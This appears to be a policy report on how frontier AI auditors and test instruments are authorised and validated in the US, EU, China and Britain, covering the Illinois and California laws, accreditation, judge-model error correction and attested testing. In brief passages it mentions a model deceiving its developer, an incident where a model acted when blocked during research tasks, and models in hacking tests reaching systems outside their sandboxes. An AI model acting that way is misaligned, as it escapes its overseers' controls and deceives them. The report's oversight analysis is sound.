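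The Illinois act would probably not have required OpenAI to report this incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An Illinois auditor would have had reason to examine the incident only if OpenAI's framework covered it.

An independent evaluation might be more likely to find such behaviour before release, for example by giving the model research tasks on a practice website and watching what it does when blocked. But the government has not yet explained how evaluations would work. Xinhua and So describe a duty to permit or allow them, which suggests that someone else would initiate them. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes companies introducing evaluations themselves, which would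 be closer to the Illinois model. The new regulator is supposed to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute, so the institute may do some of the testing.

The duties are still a proposal. When Albanese announced them, the government had not set penalty amounts or a date for introducing a bill, and it promised more consultation. In July he had expected to introduce legislation on AI standards in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Anna-Maria Arabia, who leads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and that the country needed to attract the computers used to train models. A country that only buys access to foreign models has less bargaining power, since a developer that dislikes the rules can withhold its newest model.

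### The draft federal law

When he signed the Illinois act, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. By then two members of Congress, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire "independent verification organizations" to audit them, which the federal government would license and supervise. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that requires state officials to study whether such a system would work there.

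Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment, and it imposes no duties. This draft's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and in November they were preparing their own bills on AI testing, according to EconoTimes.

A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar provisions, but only Illinois requires the federal substitute to include audits at least as strict as its own. Executive Order 14409 contains no audit requirement, so it would not qualify.

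The federal draft goes further than Illinois by requiring developers to hire a government-licensed auditor. Developers would find it harder to pick a firm that knows little about AI, and an auditor that was too lenient with its clients could lose its licence. But developers would still choose among the licensed firms, and the government would have to decide what a competent AI auditor needs to know before it could issue any licences.

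## How testers are authorised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary safety pact that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the pact doesn't define who is qualified to do these audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the pact does leave these points undefined. Illinois and the EU's Code of Practice also leave developers to make the first judgement about who is competent.

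A government can authorise testers by designating firms for a role, registering them on an official list, or relying on accreditation by a specialist body. California chose designation and registration on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Laboratories that test drinking water and toys have used accreditation for decades.

### Designation under California's SB 813

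SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an IVO to have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying suitable metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, non-profits, universities and individuals can all qualify.

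An applicant submits its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. It must also list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

The agency has not yet written the detailed criteria. When it does, it must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and choose the measurements for doing so;
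- employs or hires people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

An IVO can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. For example, a developer couldn't offer a bonus for a favourable report. Illinois has a similar ban, but in both states the assessor may still hope to be rehired.

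The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider whether an IVO has failed to follow appropriate standards, misrepresented something important, kept poor records or had conflicts of interest that impaired its independence. It must also consider other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence, and any lapses in cybersecurity.

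Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes relevant changes to its governance and funding. It doesn't have to include assessment results, so legislators may not learn from it whether any model was safe.

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements and procedures, and the act sets no date for the first designation. Illinois's audit duty also begins on 1 January 2028, so a developer choosing its first Illinois auditor may have no designated Californian firms to pick from.

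No developer has to use an IVO. An earlier version of the bill offered a much stronger incentive, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

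In the final act, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. This gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but a poor audit also does less damage because an injured person doesn't have to overcome a legal presumption based on it.

### Registration under California's AB 1405

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

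California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A firm that a developer hires to check whether it has done so would have to register. A laboratory that measures how often the developer's model writes working malware probably wouldn't, unless it did so as part of a check on legal compliance. The registry is therefore mainly for auditors of companies' controls, though some of them may also test models.

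Applicants submit:

- their business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which they conduct audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of their services in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to any standards they apply and explains the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

Auditors can redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes the information and gives each auditor a registration number, which has to appear in advertisements for covered audits. Auditors also pay an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system.

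The act doesn't mention an examination, a minimum amount of experience or grounds for refusing an applicant. The agency can adopt regulations and further professional standards, so it might add some of these later. For now, a registration number isn't proof of competence, and the registry has to state prominently that registration is not an endorsement by California.

Most of the act's requirements for auditors apply after they register. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist, and assign people who collectively have the necessary skills. They must keep records for at least ten years. The audit report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. If a developer refused to let the auditor see its incident logs, for example, the report would have to say so. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405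 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't audit its own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's safeguards couldn't audit them. It also can't assign someone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

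The rules are weaker for people moving in the other direction, from auditor to developer. An individual auditor can't seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit. The 2025 version of the bill, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have extended this ban until 12 months after the audit. Under the final act, an auditor can apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, so they might still go easy on a company they hope to work for.

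The agency must create a page on its website where people can report misconduct by registered auditors. It keeps these reports until ten years after the auditor's registration ends. Auditing firms can't stop employees from reporting what they reasonably believe to be violations, or punish them for doing so. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it gives them written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

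Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules. They must still register, but they meet the independence requirements by following their own profession's standards, and they can meet the reporting requirements in a similar way. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers.

The exemption spares accountants from following two sets of rules that largely overlap. However, the accountancy board is experienced in overseeing accountants and may not be well placed to judge whether an audit team understood a language model. An accountant could be honest, independent and careful about documentation, and still accept a safety test that a machine learning researcher would reject.

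### Accreditation of laboratories

Britain and most European countries have a single national accreditation body, while the United States has several.

The international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. To be accredited for a test of whether language models help people write malware, a laboratory would send the accreditation body its written procedures, its staff's training records, evidence that the test works, and its scope, which is the list of the exact tests it wants accredited.

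Assessors, including at least one who knows the field, would then examine the laboratory's records and watch its staff run the test. They might ask why two reviewers had scored the same answer differently, or how the laboratory would notice if the developer updated the model during the test. The laboratory would also need to estimate the uncertainty in its results and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' results. Once the laboratory had fixed any shortcomings, the accreditation body would decide whether to accredit it.

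The accreditation body would return regularly, and could suspend or withdraw the accreditation or remove individual tests from its scope. Accreditation covers only the tests in its scope, so a laboratory accredited to test firewalls can't present its jailbreak tests as accredited, even if the same people run both.

For language models, the hardest requirement is probably showing that a test measures what the laboratory thinks it does. CDT notes that AI evaluations that do this reliably are notoriously difficult to build. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it has invented, but the standard covers all kinds of testing and has no specific criteria for a good test of a language model.

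### Accreditation of certifiers

Bodies that certify products, processes and services are accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 rather than the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An applicant must show the accreditation body that it is impartial and competent, and that whoever decides to issue a certificate didn't carry out the evaluation. The applicant can't have designed the product it certifies or given the client consultancy on it. Any laboratory tests in the evaluation must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025.

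A product certifier could in principle certify a chatbot, but only against a set of requirements.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify AI *management systems*, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. A certifier seeking accreditation has to show that its auditors understand both AI and auditing, and the accreditation body typically watches them audit a client before deciding whether to accredit the certifier. The accreditation body can later suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the certifier's work deteriorates.

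A certifier assessing a company against ISO/IEC 42001 might ask who approves a new model, how the company records risks and what happens after an incident. A company with good answers is more likely to test its models properly.

Some newer services also test the technology. Desai describes one offered jointly by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The service combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a service company's controls, with technical tests of the company's AI agents. The testers repeat their tests every quarter, which is useful for products that change much faster than their developers' management procedures.

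Accreditation bodies are also trying to develop their role in AI. IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, reports that UKAS and the TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies, have formed a consortium to help ensure effective evaluation of AI technologies. The project is sensible, but forming a consortium does not by itself create an accredited test.

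### Notified bodies in the EU

Articles 28 to 37 of the EU's AI Act set out the procedure for approving notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk systems before sale. A firm applies to the notifying authority in its country. It describes the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system it is competent to assess, and attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must send other documents to prove that it meets the act's requirements.

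The authority checks that the firm is independent of the providers it will assess and of their competitors. The firm can't have helped design the systems, and it can't offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. It also needs liability insurance, secure handling of confidential information, and enough in-house expertise to judge its subcontractors' work. A member state can have its national accreditation body do the checking.

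If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relied on other documents. Accreditation is therefore optional, but it shortens approval and gives other countries more reason to trust the result.

The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation if the firm stops meeting the requirements. The Commission can also investigate a notified body whose competence it doubts. If it finds a problem and the member state doesn't correct it, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

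A notified body might encounter a language model inside a high-risk product, but its designation doesn't make it an approved tester of general-purpose models.

### Laboratories in China

One of the two approvals that Chinese laboratories can obtain is accreditation by the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) under the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 17025. CNAS accredits laboratories much as UKAS does in Britain, and publishes extra criteria for those that test software. Accreditation is voluntary, though customers may insist on it.

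The other approval, called CMA after its mark, is closer to a licence. Laboratories need it when a law or regulation requires test results to come from a qualified body. They apply to the State Administration for Market Regulation or its provincial counterpart, with evidence of their legal status, staff, premises, equipment and management system. Officials arrange a technical review before deciding. The approval lasts six years. A laboratory that obtained it by fraud loses it and can't reapply for three years.

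Filing a generative AI service requires neither approval, because the provider can assess its own model. Officials have not named the agencies that reportedly test models for the Cyberspace Administration, so outsiders can't look up whether those agencies have either approval. A Chinese laboratory may need government approval to test a physical product, so it is odd that nobody outside government can tell what qualifications a chatbot's testers have.

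### Which approvals cover language models

| Approval | What it covers | Does it cover tests of language models? |
|---|---|---|
| California designation (SB 813) | Assessment of risks from AI systems and models | It is meant to, but California has until 2028 to write the criteria |
| California registration (AB 1405) | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Not necessarily, and it starts only in 2029 |
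| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Specific laboratory tests | Only if they are in the laboratory's scope |
| ISO/IEC 17065 accreditation | Certification of products, processes and services | It can, if the certifier has suitable requirements to apply |
| ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | Certification of AI management systems | No |
| EU notified body status | Assessment of certain high-risk AI systems | Only as part of such a system |
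| Chinese laboratory approvals (CNAS and CMA) | Specific laboratory tests | Only if they are in the laboratory's approved scope |

A developer that wants an accredited assessment today can most easily get one for its management system. It could also look for a laboratory accredited to run a relevant test, but none of the arrangements for frontier models in China, the EU, the United States or Britain requires it to. The best-known outside testers of frontier models, such as METR, owe their reputations mainly to their published research. That research may be a better guide to their competence than a certificate in a different subject, but a developer's customers would need to know the field well to judge it.

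### Registering auditors before agreeing on standards

California legislators have tried to include audits in several AI bills. An earlier version of SB 53, for instance, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Illinois now does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct audits and to what standards.

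The committee cites a letter from four industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and TechCA. The groups wanted certified auditors who followed clear standards, had a duty of confidentiality and faced consequences for misconduct. But the letter opposed AB 1405, which would start to provide some of these safeguards. The chamber and TechCA also called the bill premature, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

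Their objection has merit. A firm could register by writing 500 words about itself and citing a respectable information security standard. If there was no recognised standard for the audit it sold, it could follow its own procedure. It would then put its registration number in its advertisements, where customers who hadn't read the registry's disclaimer might take it as official approval.

SB 813 is more demanding, but the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry association, raised a similar objection to it in August. The alliance complained that applicants didn't need a minimum amount of experience, a record of successful assessments, accreditation, or independent validation of their methods. The Government Operations Agency could add any of these requirements when it writes the criteria. Until it does, the alliance is right that the act leaves most of the difficult decisions to the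 agency.

Supporters reply that standards will not develop without some structure for the auditors who use them. TechEquity Action, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, argued that AB 1405 would help establish a profession of qualified auditors and document good practice. Oakland Privacy argued more modestly that a public list would help companies find an auditor to hire. The agency will also be able to compare auditors' procedures, which would be a reasonable starting point if it wanted to write a standard.

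The two bills' sponsors planned to pair the registry with official standards. In a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised "independent, verified auditors and known standards". At that stage, SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for safety above the minimum. The chamber of commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI.

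Legislators removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, about two weeks before the bill became law. The final version instead requires working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards. The agency must report their findings to the legislature. The sponsors' answer is weaker than it was in July because California will have lists of auditors but no firm commitment to write the standards they should apply.

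Registration certifies very little about an auditor's competence, but it makes conflicts of interest easier to punish, preserves evidence for ten years, and gives employees somewhere to report a dishonest audit. Financial auditing also needs rules of this kind, and its rules on conflicts of interest are useful even though they don't teach accountants how to do their work.

The more serious risk is that California registers auditors and does nothing more. If it has 80 registered auditors in 2030 and still no agreed way to audit a frontier developer, the register could make weak audits seem more credible than they are.

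### Different rules in different states

The other main objection is that every state might authorise auditors differently. TechNet told the Assembly committee that Ohio was considering its own system of independent verification organisations and that Connecticut had a pilot programme. Developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* argues that California should instead build on national and international standards.

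National accreditation bodies address this problem well by reviewing one another and agreeing to recognise one another's work, so a customer in one country can rely on a laboratory accredited in another. SB 813 doesn't require California to join such an arrangement. It does require the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, but only "to the extent practicable".

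Fragmentation burdens developers less than the objection suggests. They don't have to hire an IVO, and TechNet was criticising a version of SB 813 that still included state standards. Auditors have more reason to worry, because a firm could need registration in California, experience that satisfies an Illinois developer, and a licence in a third state. A large accountancy firm can handle the paperwork, but a team of three researchers who are excellent at testing models for biological risks might decide not to apply.

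OpenAI supported both Californian bills. Lehane explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements but will back state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed both bills, so the alliance doesn't speak for every large developer on this question, even if many of its other members agree with it.

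A federal law could create a single licensing system for auditors. The Assembly committee reports that, under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal government would set rules on licensed auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, and large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. A single licence would be simpler, but a bad decision in Washington would affect the whole country. With its own licensing system, California might license a good firm that the federal government had overlooked, or refuse one that Washington had approved too easily.

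The alliance also fears that voluntary audits will become compulsory in practice, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant in lawsuits and a developer without one might worry about how this would look to a jury. The act states that failure to meet an identified standard does not by itself create liability, but legislators didn't add the clear statement the alliance wanted, that a developer's decision not to hire an IVO couldn't be used to prove negligence. This omission is a defect if the audits are bad, because developers will then be paying mainly for legal protection, but some pressure to get a good audit is welcome.

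### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

None of the Californian rules stops a developer from choosing its own assessor. To change this, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit AI auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, help fund them and assign them to audits.

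Under the proposal, a developer that wants an audit of a new model would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm. The developer couldn't rehire an auditor for being lenient or drop one for being strict. New firms might also enter the market more easily, because they wouldn't have to persuade developers to hire an unproven auditor.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare their proposal to the oversight of auditors of public companies. They prefer federally supervised private auditors to testing by an independent federal agency, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken neutral technical oversight by such agencies. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies.

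The clearinghouse would share some of this problem because it would also be a federal body. An administration that wanted to help a particular developer could try to influence which firm got the audit. Random assignment among qualified firms would make this harder, but only if there are enough of them. If only three firms can test for biological weapons risks and two already consult for the developer, the clearinghouse has only one firm without that conflict of interest to choose.

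The fees are also a weakness, because the system is opt-in. The developers most likely to join are those that expect to do well in an audit or want to reassure their customers. A developer that expects an embarrassing result could stay out and either hire its own assessor or skip the assessment. The proposal would work better alongside a law like Illinois's, which makes an audit compulsory, because the clearinghouse could then choose the auditor for every company the law covers.

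Other proposals would pool the money without having a federal body assign every auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a fund that would pay only assessors with a record in red-teaming and strong internal security. These assessors would use approved evaluation methods, which the fund could update as AI changes. Separate management of the fund might also reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

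According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators and asked policymakers to explore licensing them. At least one company therefore supports the idea, even though it would be one of the main contributors to any such fund and would no longer choose who gets paid to examine its models.

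## How test instruments are approved and checked

In many countries, police can rely on a breath tester in court only if an authority has approved that type of device. No authority in China, the European Union, the United States or Britain appears to approve tools for testing language models in the same way. Governments and accreditation bodies approve some testing organisations, but largely leave them to choose and check their own tools.

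### Approving the tester but not the tool

To grant type approval for a breathalyser, an authority examines one example and checks that it correctly measures samples of known alcohol content. The police then buy only that type and have each unit recalibrated regularly. A court can accept the reading without studying how the device works.

China is the most likely place to find an approval scheme for language model test instruments, because it already certifies cybersecurity products. Its Cybersecurity Law requires critical network equipment, such as some routers, to pass security certification or testing before sale. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added penalties for supplying uncertified equipment, as Jin Xin reported that month on the news site Huanqiu. But the law applies to equipment that networks depend on, and nothing suggests that it covers a question bank or a judge model.

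A Chinese cybersecurity label introduced in 2026 covers a wider range of products. According to GMT8 Press, products at its top level should undergo penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The label shows how well a product resists attack but not whether it measures accurately, so a judge model that resists attack well could still mistake bad answers for good ones.

China has an approval specifically for AI security, but it is for organisations rather than test instruments. In June 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, published a guide for firms that want its first-level qualification in AI security services.

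Laboratory accreditation and California's designation of auditors come closer to approving test instruments, but in both cases the reviewer assesses how a single applicant uses an instrument. Nobody keeps a list of approved benchmarks, so a second laboratory using the same benchmark would have to justify its use separately.

A list of approved instruments would make results easier to compare, and small testers wouldn't each have to validate the same tool. But language models, unlike alcohol, change from year to year, so a set of hacking tasks that no model can solve in January may be easy for the best ones by June. Approval could also focus attention on the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Rules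 for how testers validate their instruments would probably be more useful than approving the instruments one by one.

### Question banks and benchmarks

To validate a question bank, a tester has to show that the questions cover the relevant risks and that competent reviewers would agree on which answers are acceptable. The tester also needs some evidence that a model with a good score behaves well when real users ask questions outside the bank.

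The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets the Chinese pass marks, calls for written procedures for recognising each of its 31 risks in an answer. It does not call for providers to measure how often two reviewers who follow those procedures disagree, or for evidence that the score predicts what users will see.

A question bank can therefore meet every numerical requirement and still have gaps. The minimum for risks to a person's health is 20 questions, and a provider could write all 20 about adults who take too much medicine and none about teenagers who starve themselves. The provider checks its own bank, though officials might notice the gap when they read the filing or happen to ask about eating disorders in their own tests.

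Testers usually share benchmarks, so more people can look for faults in them. Deciding what a score means is harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, argues that completing a task conclusively shows that a model has the capability. How far that capability carries over to other settings is unclear. If a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, a tester can predict roughly how it will do on similar puzzles, but not whether it could break into a hospital's network.

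Low scores are even harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have written poor instructions, allowed too little time or provided a broken tool. Testers have to rule out these other explanations before reporting that a model can't do something.

### How much depends on luck

Even a good question bank gives an uncertain result, because the tester sees only a sample of the model's answers. For example, a model that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time in the long run should fail under China's pass mark of 90 per cent. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, it will average 890 acceptable ones, but the number typically varies by about 10 in either direction, so the model will reach 900 and pass about one time in six.

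A model with a true rate of 91 per cent should pass, but it fails about one time in eight. These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the bank contains many near-copies of the same question, chance has a larger effect on the result.

A provider can also raise its chance of passing by repeating the test. If the provider of the 89 per cent model draws three fresh samples and reports the best result, its chance of reporting a pass rises to about 43 per cent. The filing would reveal this only if it listed every attempt.

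The Chinese standard gives some protection against a substandard model passing by chance, because the model must pass on two samples, one judged by people and the other by software. With perfect judging and independent samples, the 89 per cent model would pass both only about 3 per cent of the time. But requiring two passes also makes better models more likely to fail, and the 91 per cent model would fail at least one nearly a quarter of the time.

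A regulator more worried about passing bad models could ask for a margin. It would have to require at least 916 good answers in 1,000 to keep a model at exactly 90 per cent from passing more than 5 per cent of the time. It could also ask for a bigger sample. With 10,000 answers, the 89 per cent model would pass less than one time in a thousand, but few testers can afford to have people read that many.

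### Judge models and how to correct them

Testers who can't read every answer often use a judge model to label each one acceptable or unacceptable. To validate the judge, they compare its labels with people's labels on a sample and calculate the share of bad answers it accepts and the share of good answers it rejects. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because accepting bad answers raises the tested model's score and rejecting good ones lowers it.

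If a judge accepts 5 per cent of bad answers and rejects 2 per cent of good ones, its errors change a model's measured rate. For a model that gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, the judge accepts on average 882 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. The measured rate is therefore 88.7 per cent, while the true rate is 90 per cent.

| Model's true rate | Average measured rate | Chance of passing with perfect judging | Chance of passing with this judge |
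|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 86.8% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 89% | 87.8% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 53% | 10% |
| 91% | 89.6% | 88% | 37% |
| 92% | 90.6% | 99% | 75% |

In effect, this judge raises the pass mark to 91.4 per cent. A judge that accepted half of the bad answers and still rejected only 2 per cent of the good ones would lower it to 83.3 per cent, because a model with that true rate would score 90 per cent on average. A developer that chooses its own judge therefore has some control over how hard the test is, even if somebody else set the pass mark.

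Testers can correct for both errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (measured rate − A) ÷ (1 − A − R)

A is the share of bad answers the judge accepts, and R is the share of good answers it rejects. In the example, (0.887 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.02) gives 0.90, the correct figure. The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that A and R add up to less than 1.

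But testers have to estimate A and R from a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. If the set contains 100 good and 100 bad answers and yields exactly the error rates above, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 87 to 95 per cent, which is too wide to decide whether the model should pass.

Most of that uncertainty comes from R, because most of the model's answers are good. The tester would learn more from having people label additional good answers than additional bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each, with the results used to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

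A judge's error rates can also differ from one tested model to another. For instance, it might always classify blunt refusals correctly but misclassify long, sympathetic ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that testers justify using the same calibration for different models, and warns that a small remaining bias can cause two nearly equal models to be ranked in the wrong order. Its checklist includes reporting the judge's error rates and stating whether the scores are raw or corrected.

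The Chinese standard requires much less. Software used to judge answers should cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The sample that people judge is a partial check, since a large difference between their results and the software's would suggest a problem. But the provider draws the two samples separately, so it wouldn't necessarily learn which answers the software had misjudged. The provider could easily also have people and software label the same few hundred answers and report both error rates.

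### Secret and published tests

If a tester publishes its questions, other people can check them for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and missing subjects. But developers can also train their models on the questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them.

The Chinese standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but the standard doesn't clearly require a separate bank for the assessment. It calls for providers to update the assessment bank at least monthly but doesn't specify how many questions should be new. A model might have learned acceptable answers to all 2,000 questions in its bank. If the provider then replaced 100 of them and the model handled 80 per cent of the new ones well, it would score 99 per cent on the whole bank, far above its rate on unfamiliar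 questions.

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training models on them. In tests for dangerous capabilities, secrecy also avoids giving away dangerous information. The drawback, as with a classified American benchmark, is that outsiders can't spot faulty questions.

Testers also have to keep their benchmarks secret. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its publicly accessible systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. If somebody stole a secret benchmark and passed it to a developer, the tester might see only that the developer's next model scored higher.

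Testers could publish their method and retired questions, keep current questions secret, and let a second body inspect the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. They could also give the model a published set of questions and a new, secret set of similar difficulty. A model that scored 97 per cent on the published set and 82 per cent on the secret one has probably seen the published questions, or something very like them.

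### Test software

Test software sends questions to the model, collects the answers and calculates the score. An error in the software can easily look like a property of the model. For example, if the software cuts off long answers, a model that gives a warning and then dangerous instructions could appear safe.

Testers can validate the software by running it on cases with known results. A dummy model that refuses everything should get a refusal rate of 100 per cent, and a task should register as solved when the tester supplies the solution. Testers normally do these checks themselves. Outsiders can repeat them when the software is open source, as the British institute's Inspect is, but they can't tell whether a particular tester used an altered copy.

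### Proving which test was run

A reader of a published score usually has to trust that the tester ran the stated test on the stated model. Attested testing replaces some of this trust with evidence from secure hardware. The hardware provides a "trusted execution environment", an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside.

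Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up and issues a signed statement of the software it is running, which the auditor and the developer can check.
3. The auditor sends in the test and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted. Neither can read the other's material.
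4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. A public log receives the result, together with "hashes" of the model and the test. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

The developer can later run the model for customers in the same kind of environment, so they can check its hash against the one in the log. A mismatch would expose a developer that had one model tested and sold another.

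The method also reduces the disadvantages of secret tests. The hash commits the auditor to a particular set of questions without revealing them. If the auditor later published the questions, anyone could confirm that they were the ones in the original test.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the costs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write.

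| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, sealed environment | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no sealed environment | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no sealed environment | $0.12 | 202 |

At these prices, the sealed test cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. Sealing the environment multiplied the price by 2.2. Most of the remaining difference came from using an ordinary processor, which cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU and was about 100 times slower.

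A simple test would still cost little. At those rates, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. Time is the bigger problem for tests with long tasks, since a run of a million tokens would take more than six days.

The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version. That version scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The hardware can prove that one version came from the other, but the compressed model's score is only an approximate guide to the model that customers use. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in sealing to cut the overhead to a factor of about five, but when they wrote, such GPUs couldn't share one sealed model, and the largest models need many GPUs.

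Users of the method must trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon's cloud business. Researchers have found ways to attack sealed environments, and a successful attack could leak both the developer's model and the auditor's questions. Attestation also does not measure the quality of the test, so a useless question bank would get the same cryptographic proof as an excellent one.

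### Test environments that reached real systems

To measure a model's hacking ability, testers normally give it computers to attack inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other systems, and hide a piece of text there for it to find. They should check that the model can't reach anything outside the sandbox and that it can solve the task by the intended route. Several incidents in 2026 showed that well-regarded testers had not always made both checks.

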